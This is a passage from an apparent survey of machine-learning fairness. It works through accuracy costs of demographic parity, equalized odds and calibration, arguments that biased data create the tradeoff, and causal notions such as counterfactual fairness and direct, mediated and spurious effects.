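Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound that requires no data beyond the base rates. Take a group with base rate p, and suppose that a predictor flags a share q of it. If q is below p, the predictor misses at least p − q of the group, and if q is above p, it wrongly flags at least q − p. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |p − q|. Demographic parity makes q the same in both groups, so

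error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 30 percentage points, even if the features allow perfect prediction. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or more, and if the groups are of equal size, the average error is also at least 15%. When the features do allow perfect prediction, a predictor can reach this minimum by flagging 35% of each group. Its errors are then the 15% of the first group that it should have flagged but didn't, and the 15% of the second that it wrongly flagged.

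The bound gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, whereas the overall error rate weights them by size and can therefore be misleading. Suppose the second group is a tenth of the population. Flagging half of each group then allows perfect predictions for the majority and a 30% error rate for the minority. The overall error rate is only 3%, but all the errors fall on the minority.

Requiring only approximate parity lowers the minimum total error but does not eliminate it. If the shares flagged in the two groups may differ by 10 points, then by the same steps the errors must add up to at least 20 points instead of 30.

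The floor applies to error rather than excess loss, so it constrains little when prediction is poor. In the COMPAS table, the base rates differ by 12 points, so under demographic parity the two error rates must add up to at least 12 points. The actual error rates, 36% and 33%, add up to 69 points, far above that floor.

Zhao and Gordon wrote about fair representations, a popular method in which a neural network first transforms the features so that they no longer reveal group membership. Any predictor built on such features satisfies demographic parity, so the floor applies to all of them. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a stronger result for features that also hide the group among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, these features carry no information about the outcome, for the same reason that a predictor satisfying both demographic parity and equalized odds can do no better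 than chance. Features that hide the group only partly can keep some information, and Matsui Smola and Smola derive the Pareto frontier between hiding the group and keeping information about the outcome. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness one must give up for the same amount of information.

### The exact cost for scores

For numerical predictions, such as salaries or risk scores, the predictor with the lowest expected squared error without a fairness constraint is f*(x, a), the average outcome among people with features x in group a. The excess loss of any other predictor g is exactly E[(f* − g)²], its average squared distance from f*. The best predictor satisfying demographic parity is therefore the one closest to f* by this measure among those that give every group the same distribution of predictions.

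The cheapest way to turn one distribution of numbers into another is to keep everyone in order, matching the 10th percentile of one to the 10th percentile of the other, and so on. The average squared movement is the squared Wasserstein distance, W². Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic and colleagues independently proved that, if the optimal predictions vary continuously within each group,

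excess loss = the minimum, over all common distributions ν, of Σ wₐ × W²(μₐ, ν),

where wₐ is group a's share of the population and μₐ is the distribution of its optimal predictions. For two groups with shares w and 1 − w, the best common distribution takes the weighted average of the groups' values at each percentile. The formula then reduces to w(1 − w) × W²(μ₁, μ₂).

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the best fair predictor with salaries. Suppose that one group makes up 30% of candidates, and a candidate at its 80th percentile has a market salary of $50,000. A candidate at the other group's 80th percentile has a market salary of $60,000. The predictor assigns both candidates 0.3 × 50,000 + 0.7 × 60,000 = $57,000. The first gains $7,000 and the second loses $3,000, but each keeps the same rank within their own group. If the groups differ by $10,000 at every percentile, the average squared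 change, with salaries in thousands, is 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9 = 21, which matches the short formula, 0.3 × 0.7 × 100.

Demographic parity always increases the loss when base rates differ, because it requires both groups to have the same average score, while each group's optimal scores average to its base rate. The excess loss is at least w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)², which is 0.0225 for equal-sized groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In this example, the excess loss is exactly 0.0225 if the features carry no information beyond group membership, because the best score under parity is 0.35 for everyone. It rises to 0.075 if the features predict the outcome perfectly.

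Moving every prediction halfway to its fair value halves the gap between the group averages but, because the loss is squared, adds only a quarter as much loss as full parity. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) starts from the same identity, which equates the increase in loss under parity with the unfairness of the unconstrained optimum, and extends the approach to causal fairness conditions.

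### The cost for yes/no decisions

The formula does not hold for error rates. For yes/no predictions, squared error equals the share of mistakes, but Le Gouic and colleagues point out that the formula compares this with the squared error of the best score. A score can take values such as 0.7, which a yes/no predictor cannot output, so part of the difference is unrelated to fairness.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the yes/no case directly. Let η(x) be the probability of a positive outcome and η̄(x) the probability of belonging to the protected group, both given the features. Without a fairness condition, the best rule predicts 1 when η(x) exceeds a threshold c. With a limit on the group gap, it predicts 1 when

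η(x) > c + λ × (η̄(x) − c̄),

where λ reflects how strict the limit is and c̄ is a constant from the fairness measure. If the protected group would otherwise receive too many positive predictions, λ is positive, and the threshold is higher for people whose features suggest that they belong to it. This works even when the model does not know anyone's group. When it does, η̄(x) is always 0 or 1, and the rule becomes the pair of thresholds found by Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

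Any accuracy lost to demographic parity comes from the people whose predictions it changes, and each change adds to the loss in proportion to the distance between η(x) and the threshold c. With a threshold of one half, changing the prediction for someone with a 55% probability raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%. For someone with a 95% probability, it rises from 5% to 95%. A good predictor leaves few people near the threshold, so few predictions can be changed with only a small loss of accuracy. Demographic parity can therefore reduce accuracy more as the features improve.

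Menon and Williamson also describe the shape of the Pareto frontier. The excess loss is zero when the unconstrained optimum already meets the limit. Under stricter limits, if the limit applies to the difference in the groups' positive rates, the frontier is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap adds at least as much loss as the one before.

How strict a limit on the group gap can be before it reduces accuracy depends on how closely the outcome and the protected attribute are aligned. In one of their examples, a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the outcome is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to the protected group when x is above some value t. If t is 0, outcome and group coincide, and the perfect predictor has a group gap of 100 points. If t is 0.5, it flags everyone in the protected group and a third of everyone else, a gap of 67 points, so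 any looser limit leaves accuracy unchanged. As the limit tightens below 67 points, accuracy falls linearly, because every changed prediction is certain to be wrong.

### Ranking the criteria by cost

Requiring calibration within groups does not reduce accuracy at the optimum, because the unconstrained optimum is already calibrated within any group it can identify. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) extends this result to imperfect models. For squared error, the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the model's excess loss over the best score that uses both the features and the group. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.04. The guarantee is weak if the group matters for prediction and the features do not reveal it. In tests on census income data and the Broward data, ordinary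 training produced nearly calibrated scores, even for attributes the model did not use.

Liu and colleagues also proved that when base rates differ, a model close enough to the optimum must violate demographic parity and, unless prediction is perfect, equalized odds.

Calibration is so easy to satisfy that it also rules out little. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a decision maker who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants re-offend. The decision maker gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores all information about white defendants and gives each of them a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet if the decision maker detains everyone who scores above 30%, only Black defendants are detained.

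Extending calibration from scores to decisions also reduces accuracy. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, studied a strict form of predictive parity, in which positive predictions must be right equally often in both groups, and so must negative predictions. Applying one threshold to calibrated scores generally violates this condition. For Black and white borrowers' FICO credit scores, the most accurate rule was right 88.2% of the time, and the best rule meeting the condition was right 86.8% of the time. When they predicted income for men and women in California, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

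A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, regard this as the criterion's main advantage over demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces accuracy when one group is harder to predict than another, because the error rates for every group must then match what is achievable for the hardest one.

The ranking depends on the quality of the features, as a small example shows. Two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. A test is correct for 90% of both positives and negatives in the first group, and for 80% of both in the second. Following the test is optimal and gives error rates of 10% and 20%, an average of 15%. The second group's error cannot be lowered, so satisfying equalized odds means raising the first group's error to 20%.

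Demographic parity requires closing a different gap, since the test flags 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. The solution that adds the least error is to clear 18% of the first group despite their positive results. These people each have a 90% chance of actually being positive, so clearing them adds 14.4 points to the first group's error rate, or 7.2 points averaged across the two groups.

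| Condition | Excess error with this test | Excess error with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 5 points | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 7.2 points | 15 points |

Hardt and colleagues found the same order in a simulation of lending that used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 across four racial groups. The lender profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. To maximize profit with no fairness condition, it sets a separate cutoff for each group, at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default. With one cutoff for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. It earned 92.8% under equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity. The size of these losses depends on the 82% figure, and real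 lenders would not necessarily lose the same share of profit.

When base rates differ, requiring demographic parity always raises the lowest squared error that scores can achieve. For yes/no predictions, it sometimes adds no error, such as when flagging nobody is already optimal. Equalized odds can reduce accuracy more than demographic parity does. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 0.5, and a test flags half of each group but is right for 90% of one and 60% of the other. The test already satisfies demographic parity, so requiring it adds no error, while equalized odds raises the first group's error from 10% to 40%.

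## The view that flawed data create the trade-off

Estimates of how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity usually treat the recorded outcomes as true. Other researchers reject that assumption. If biased officials labelled one group's members, or if the group's successful members rarely entered the data, the model that best fits the records is not the one that is right about the most people. Constraining a model normally makes it less accurate, but Blum and Stangl point out in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that when the data have skewed the objective, a constraint may keep training from selecting the wrong model. On this view, much of the accuracy that a fair model appears to lose is only agreement with incorrect records.

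### What the records stand for

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. They distinguish the observed space of recorded facts from the construct space, which contains what a decision maker wants to know but cannot observe. A college may care about an applicant's perseverance and potential, but it has only questionnaires and grades. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same distinction to offences and arrests.

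A model's inputs come only from the observed space, so any claim that its decisions are fair to people as they really are needs an assumption about how that space relates to the construct space. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the differences that matter for the task. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ overall in the construct space, so any gap in the records comes from the way people were observed. Some people hold the second assumption as a moral position. They accept that the groups may differ at present but think the decision maker should treat them as if they did not.

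The assumption affects which fairness criterion makes sense. Demographic parity gives similar groups similar decisions if the groups are equal, but it gives different decisions to people with the same merits if the groups differ and the records are accurate. Equalized odds relies on the recorded outcomes being right. Friedler and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions about constructs and observations explicitly. This applies equally to someone who trains a model on the records as they stand.

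### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl worked out when a fairness constraint can undo bias in the data. In their model, the data about one group are accurate, while the data about a disadvantaged group have one or both of two flaws. Labelling bias gives each truly positive case in that group a fixed chance of being recorded as a negative, and under-representation gives each one a fixed chance of never entering the data. They also assume that the best possible rule flags the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, so the true base rates are equal.

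Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, is the constraint that works in the widest range of cases. The model has to satisfy it on the flawed data because no other data are available.

Suppose a firm wants to predict which applicants will do well in a job, and trains its model on managers' ratings of past employees. The employees fall into two groups of 1,000. In each group, 500 employees had a strong test result, and 400 of them did well. The other 500 had a weak result, and 100 of them did well. The most accurate rule is therefore to predict success for everyone with a strong result and no one else, which is right for 80% of each group. The managers rated the first group correctly but recorded half of the second group's good workers as failures.

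| | Actually did well, each group | Recorded as doing well, first group | Recorded as doing well, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong result (500 people) | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Weak result (500 people) | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In the second group, only 40% of people with a strong result have a good rating, so the model that best fits the ratings flags nobody in that group. Its true positive rate is 80% in the first group and zero in the second, which violates equal opportunity. Flagging everyone with a strong result satisfies the constraint, because it flags 400 of the 500 recorded successes in the first group and 200 of the 250 in the second, or 80% of each. No other rule that satisfies the constraint fits the ratings better.

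| Rule | Accuracy against the ratings | Accuracy against actual performance |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% |

Measured against the ratings, fairness costs 5 percentage points. Measured against how people actually performed, it gains 15.

Other criteria are less reliable. With these ratings, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in the first group and 40% in the second, where many of the recorded false positives are good workers with bad ratings. The rule therefore violates equalized odds. It satisfies demographic parity here, but may not when a group is under-represented. If four fifths of the second group's good workers were missing from the data and the other ratings were correct, the best rule would flag 50% of the first group and only 30% of the recorded members of the second.

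Equal opportunity also has limits. Blum and Stangl's result requires that the outcomes not be too noisy and that the accurately recorded group be large enough. If the first group had 400 members and the second 1,600, flagging nobody would satisfy the constraint and match 70% of the ratings, while the best rule would match only 68%, so the constraint would lead the firm to a useless model. The managers must also overlook good workers in the second group at the same rate, whatever their results. If they had overlooked 60% of those with strong results but 10% of those with weak results, the best rule would have a recorded true positive rate of 64% in that group, and equal opportunity would exclude it.

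*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, with simple conditions on the amount of bias. The result requires the most accurate model for the true population to be fair and robust. If that model violates equal opportunity, imposing equal opportunity cannot recover it.

A firm that is confident the two groups perform equally well can also fix the problem more directly, by counting each good rating in the second group three times. This raises the weighted share of good ratings in that group to 50%, the same as in the first group. Ordinary training then flags everyone with a strong result. Blum and Stangl also consider this kind of reweighting. In the example, the firm benefits from knowing that the base rates are equal, and the fairness constraint is one way to use that knowledge.

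### Ideal distributions

Biased features can also produce a trade-off, even when the labels are correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with exam scores in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019). Half of each group is qualified, and the scores of qualified and unqualified people are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the qualified from the unqualified less well.

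The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other group. These cutoffs reject 2.3% of the qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other, which violates equal opportunity. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 makes both rates 2.3%, but 15.9% of the second group's unqualified members then pass the exam, and that group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues use Chernoff information, which approximates the lowest achievable error on a logarithmic scale, to measure how well a group's scores separate its positives from its negatives. In the exam example, it is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. They prove that, in terms of these approximate error rates, accuracy and equal opportunity conflict when the groups' Chernoff information differs. They also prove that there is always a pair of "ideal" score distributions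 for the disadvantaged group that would make the fair cutoff the most accurate one and the group as easy to classify as the privileged group. In the example, the ideal scores of the unqualified members average 0 instead of 1. With those scores, a cutoff of 2 is best for both groups, and both have an error of 2.3%.

The theorem shows only that such distributions exist mathematically, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they are not unique. Moving the unqualified members' average to 0 makes a cutoff of 2 optimal, but so does leaving it at 1 and moving the qualified members' average from 4 to 3, although the group is then harder to classify. Dutta and colleagues propose choosing the pair closest to the recorded data. Closeness is a reasonable way to break ties, but it is not evidence of anyone's real ability. In this example's ideal world, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group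 deserve lower scores than they received, whereas the usual complaint about biased exams is that they score disadvantaged people too low.

Dutta and colleagues' result on collecting more data does not depend on an ideal world. A new feature makes a group easier to classify exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. If the disadvantaged group takes a second test, with independent errors and average scores of 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people, the lowest achievable error in predicting that group's real outcomes falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. The objection that extra tests burden the group they are supposed to help has some force, and Dutta and colleagues reply that everyone could take the tests.

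### Testing against a different yardstick

Testing this view requires data that are less biased than the training data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, created such data by changing the proportions of the groups. They assume that only these proportions change and that the model's error within each group stays the same.

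Suppose an ordinary model misclassifies 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while a model constrained to have equal error rates misclassifies 20% of each. If the majority makes up 90% of the population, the ordinary model has the lower overall error, 13% against 20%. If the groups are the same size, the constrained model does better, with 20% against 25%. They tie when the majority makes up two thirds of the population. Maity and colleagues prove the general version of this rule and show that a constraint can reduce accuracy in the target population even when the best model for that population is fair.

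Their test on the Broward County data divided defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. They trained one model with a strict equalized-odds limit and another with a loose one. For the target population, they took a subset of the test data in which the four groups were the same size and the share of re-offenders was unchanged. Over 100 random splits, the strict model was right 65.2% of the time on this balanced population and the loose model 63.4%, a gain of 1.8 points for the strict model. On the original mix, the strict model was right 66.0% of the time and the loose model 66.8%, a loss of 0.8 points. Each figure has a reported margin of about one point.

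This supports the claim that the choice of population for measuring accuracy can determine whether fairness appears to help. It does not show that the constraint corrected biased records, because both tests used the same re-offending labels. The balanced population also does not represent Broward County more accurately, because the four groups are not equally common among defendants there.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a school dataset with two sets of labels, whereas the Broward test had only one. Each of the 856 records contains a student's actual school outcome and a guess by people who were asked to predict it. The researchers trained models on the guesses, which they assume are much more biased, and tested the models against both sets of labels. The protected attributes were sex and parents' education.

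The models showed the usual trade-off when scored against the guesses, but when they were scored against actual outcomes, accuracy rose as the predictions became fairer. Methods that had kept the most accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual outcomes, so someone relying on a standard benchmark could have picked the wrong method.

This is better evidence for the view than a simulation, because the researchers did not construct the second set of labels to satisfy a fairness condition. But it comes from one small dataset, and the actual school results may also be biased. Guesses made for a study may differ from the records of a court or a bank. Defrance and colleagues call for more datasets with two sets of labels, which they say are rare.

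### Causal versions of the argument

Knowing how bias entered the data can show which constraint would remove it. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they belonged to a different group. They consider three ways an outcome and a protected attribute could become associated in the data without either causing the other.

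- Measurement error: police are more likely to record one group's crimes, although the groups commit crimes equally often. In this case, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
- Selection on the outcome: a medical dataset includes only people who had laboratory tests, and both being ill and being well off make testing more likely. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalized odds.
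- Selection on the features: a bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to a form of calibration.

Under either kind of selection, the counterfactually fair predictor that best fits the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the population without selection. When selection depends on the outcome, this also requires the overall share of positives to be the same with and without selection. For measurement error, Anthis and Veitch find no simple condition, because the training data never contain the true labels.

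They tested this on census income records to which they had added an artificial protected attribute and then each flaw in turn.

| Flaw added | Ordinary model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Ordinary model, unbiased data | Fair model, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

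The fair model gained most where labels were wrong, but even there it was 4.7 points less accurate than a model trained on the unbiased data. When the data were selected based on the features, fairness made almost no difference on either dataset.

The theorem assumes that the association between attribute and outcome is "purely spurious". This means that changing the attribute does not change the outcome, and that once the attribute is known, only features the attribute does not affect can help predict the outcome. This assumption excludes mediators, such as education when sex affects earnings through it.

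Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, judge predictions by an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through mediators. They call it the FiND world, for "fictitious and normatively desired". If there is no confounding, outcomes in that world are independent of the attribute, so base rates are equal and the world falls by definition under an exception to the impossibility theorems. A predictor trained on features from that world satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, and enforcing any of them does not reduce accuracy there.

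Nobody can collect data from such a world, so Leininger and colleagues approximated it by adjusting the features and outcomes that the attribute affects. They tested two adjustment methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had gaps of 11 to 19 points between the groups on four fairness measures. After adjustment, every gap was 2.5 points or less. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative, was 0.716 before adjustment and 0.712 or 0.713 after.

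The original model was scored against lenders' actual decisions and the others against adjusted ones, so those last figures do not measure what a lender would give up for fairness. The low gaps show that the adjustments made the groups' data similar, but they cannot show that the adjusted applicants resemble the ones a fair society would have produced.

### A badly weighted baseline

A fairness constraint can make a model give more weight to a group that is scarce in the training data. Asiaee and Aryan recommend correcting the group proportions before judging a fairness method, and they tested whether apparent gains remain after that correction. They trained models to predict income from 1,000 census records, 5% of them from women, and tested the models on a population that was half women.

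A model trained the ordinary way was right 74.8% of the time, and one trained with demographic parity was right 76.2% of the time, so demographic parity appeared to add 1.4 percentage points. But ordinary training with corrected weights reached 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than the model trained with demographic parity.

The exact size of this reversal is doubtful. In another test in the same paper, ordinary training reached 82.3% with the same number of records and an even smaller share of women, which is hard to reconcile with 74.8%. The results from larger samples are clearer. When women made up 10% of the training data, requiring demographic parity lowered accuracy with corrected weights from 83.1% to 78.5%. On the COMPAS data, with Black defendants making up 30% of the training data and half of the test data, the corresponding drop was from 66.6% to 62.1%.

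The criticism applies directly to the COMPAS gain that Maity and colleagues reported, because they did not reweight their baseline to match the balanced population. Correct weights might have produced some or all of the 1.8 points without any fairness constraint. The second COMPAS test does not show how much of the gain would remain with correct weights, because the two tests used different criteria and target populations.

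Correcting group proportions does not correct false labels. If managers give good workers in a group bad ratings, giving that group more weight also gives the bad ratings more weight. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the relation between features and labels within each group is the same in training and in use, so their work does not affect Blum and Stangl's argument or the school experiment.

### One set of records, two explanations

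A more basic objection is that one cannot tell from the data whether they are biased. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), a critique of Friedler and colleagues' framework, emphasises that construct spaces are unknowable, so anyone who relies on them has to assume what they contain.

The accuracy gain in the hiring example depends on the assumption. Suppose the managers had rated everyone correctly, and only 250 people in the second group really did well. The firm's records would be the same, but the unconstrained model would now classify 77.5% of people correctly and the fair one 72.5%, so equal opportunity would lower real accuracy by 5 points instead of raising it by 15. The firm could not use any statistical test on those records to determine which situation it was in.

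Evidence from outside the dataset can sometimes show whether its labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by citing offences that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. The school dataset had actual results to compare with the guesses. A firm could ask new assessors to rate a sample of its employees without knowing their group. When such evidence shows that the labels are wrong, lower accuracy against those labels is a poor reason to reject a fairness constraint.

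Better measurement would not settle the case for the FiND world, because its outcomes are meant to differ from what really happened. Suppose past discrimination has lowered one group's incomes, so its members default on loans more often. The records of those defaults may be accurate, and a bank that lends as if the discrimination had never occurred will still bear the resulting defaults. Leininger and colleagues call for removing the attribute's effects on the ground that society considers them unjust, which is a moral claim about causes, not a claim that the outcomes were recorded wrongly. They use the strictest version, which treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, but note that their definition can be adapted to let some causal paths remain.

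## The view that only some causal pathways must be closed

Demographic parity requires the gap between groups to be zero, whatever produced it. But part of a pay gap between men and women may come from employers paying equally qualified people differently, part from differences in experience, and part from differences in age that sex did not cause. Many researchers think these parts differ morally, so they ask which of them a designer should remove. On this view, some gaps are acceptable, and a gap of zero can hide unfair treatment because the parts can cancel out.

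### Explained gaps

Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders published an early version of the idea in 2013, without a causal diagram. Their article on "explainable discrimination" separates the part of a gap that acceptable features explain from the part they do not.

Freedman and colleagues' reweighting of the Berkeley admissions is a split of this kind. Across the six largest departments, the choice of department explains slightly more than the whole gap, and the small unexplained remainder favours women. Corbett-Davies and colleagues followed the same logic when they required equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

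The weakness of this approach is that almost any feature can "explain" a gap statistically. A firm that promotes only men could explain its entire pay gap by job title. Judging whether that explanation is acceptable requires knowing how people got their job titles, which is a causal question.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, expressed the idea using causal diagrams. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute affects it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable at Berkeley, it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through department, but not directly.

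Under this definition, every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe the opposite starting point, where every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home, that depends on the attribute and that the designer judges should not affect the prediction. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains that it is called a proxy because using it has almost the same effect on the decision as using the attribute itself.

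Deleting a proxy from a model's inputs does not remove its influence if it affects other inputs. Suppose a lender regards neighbourhood, P, as a proxy, and each point on a neighbourhood index adds 3 points to an applicant's savings score, X. A model that uses only X is still influenced by neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues would give the model both variables and have it predict from X − 3P. Moving an applicant to a neighbourhood one point higher then raises both X and 3P by 3, so the prediction stays the same. Formally, they require the distribution of predictions, P(Ŷ | do(P = p)), to be the same for every p, where "do" means setting the proxy to a value rather than observing that value.

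Removing unresolved discrimination can even require using the protected attribute as an input. Suppose that qualifications, E, are a resolving variable, and that interviewers mark down members of one group (A = 1) by 2 points, so that the interview score is X = E − 2A plus random noise. A model that takes A as an input can use X + 2A, which reverses the penalty and keeps the score's information about qualifications. Without A, the model has to ignore the interview score and loses that information.

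Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on frequencies can always detect unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues. In both scenarios, one of the two features always equals the other plus an amount that depends on the group.

- In one scenario, the group affects the first feature, which affects the outcome. The best score is simply the first feature. If that feature is resolving, as income might be, there is no unresolved discrimination.
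- In the other, the group affects the outcome directly, and the outcome affects the second feature. The best score is the second feature plus a bonus or penalty for group membership, which is unresolved discrimination.

With suitable numbers, the two scenarios produce identical data, so demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are each satisfied in both scenarios or in neither. The data match only if effects cancel exactly. That would be a coincidence in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that it readily happens when someone designs a predictor. The model that uses X − 3P relies on such cancellation.

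### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the individual. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, and for every other group a′ and prediction y,

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷₐ′ is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′. Calculating it means using what is known about the person to infer their hidden background characteristics, U, then changing the group to a′ and recomputing everything that the group affects.

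Their main example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose the liking for red cars is X = A + U, where A is race (0 or 1) and U is aggressiveness. A driver in group 1 with X = 3 must have U = 2, and in group 0 the same driver would have had X = 2. A price based on X alone would therefore change with the driver's race, but a price based on X − A would not. In this example, the model has to include race to make the price fair.

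A predictor is always counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the protected attribute does not affect. Few recorded facts qualify, so Kusner and colleagues usually have to infer hidden ones. They tested this by predicting first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex affect entrance exam scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. One model inferred a hidden quantity called "knowledge", which they assumed was independent of race and sex. Another used the part of each student's scores that race and sex did not predict. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all features, 0.929 with inferred knowledge and 0.918 with the unpredicted part. These errors are measured against the grades students received, which the researchers believe are biased.

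Researchers dispute how much this criterion adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) take opposite sides in their titles. If there is no confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Under counterfactual fairness, moving everyone in group 0 to group 1 would leave the distribution of their predictions unchanged. Without confounding, the two groups have the same distribution of background characteristics, so after the move, group 0's predictions would be distributed like group 1's. The two distributions must therefore already be equal.

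Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose talent, U, has the same distribution in both groups, symmetric around zero, and a predictor returns U for one group and −U for the other. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the prediction for a person with a talent of 2 would go from 2 to −2 if their group changed.

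Confounding is a further reason the criteria differ. Race does not cause age, so a counterfactually fair predictor may use age, and a gap between racial groups remains if one group is older. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, as protected too. *Causal Fairness Analysis* objects that associations often arise from historical processes that no dataset records. For example, China's one-child policy shifted the sex ratio mainly in urban areas, so sex and place of residence can be associated even though neither causes the other.

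Counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between mediators, which is its main limitation for deciding which paths to close. Changing someone's sex also changes their education, experience, choice of department and everything else that sex affects, and the prediction must stay the same under the combined change. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific variants for cases where some of these effects are acceptable.

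### Direct, mediated and spurious effects

To judge the parts of a gap separately, one needs a definition of each. Let the attribute A be 0 or 1. Write Y₀ and Y₁ for the outcomes a person would have if A were set to 0 or to 1, and W₀ for the values the mediators would take if A were set to 0. Then Y₁,W₀ is the outcome if the attribute were 1 but the mediators stayed as they would have been under 0. With E for the average over everyone, the three effects are:

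- **Direct effect:** E[Y₁,W₀] − E[Y₀]
- **Mediated effect:** E[Y₁] − E[Y₁,W₀]
- **Spurious effect:** (E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y₁]) − (E[Y | A = 0] − E[Y₀])

The direct effect is the change in the average outcome when the attribute changes but the mediators do not. The mediated effect is the further change when the mediators change in response. Statisticians call these two effects "natural" because the mediators take the values they would naturally have under one group or the other. The spurious effect is the rest of the observed difference between the groups, which arises because the groups also differ in characteristics that the attribute did not cause.

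Adding the three lines cancels every term except E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], so

group gap = direct effect + mediated effect + spurious effect.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* proves a version of this decomposition that measures the mediated effect in the opposite direction and subtracts it, which gives the same total. Replacing Y with Ŷ decomposes the gap in a model's predictions.

Suppose an employer pays men $2,000 more than women of the same age and experience. Being a man also leads to 3 more years of experience on average, and each year adds $1,000 to pay. The men in the workforce are also 4 years older on average, although sex did not cause this age difference, and each year of age adds $500. The direct effect is therefore $2,000, the mediated effect $3,000 and the spurious effect $2,000, so men earn $7,000 more on average.

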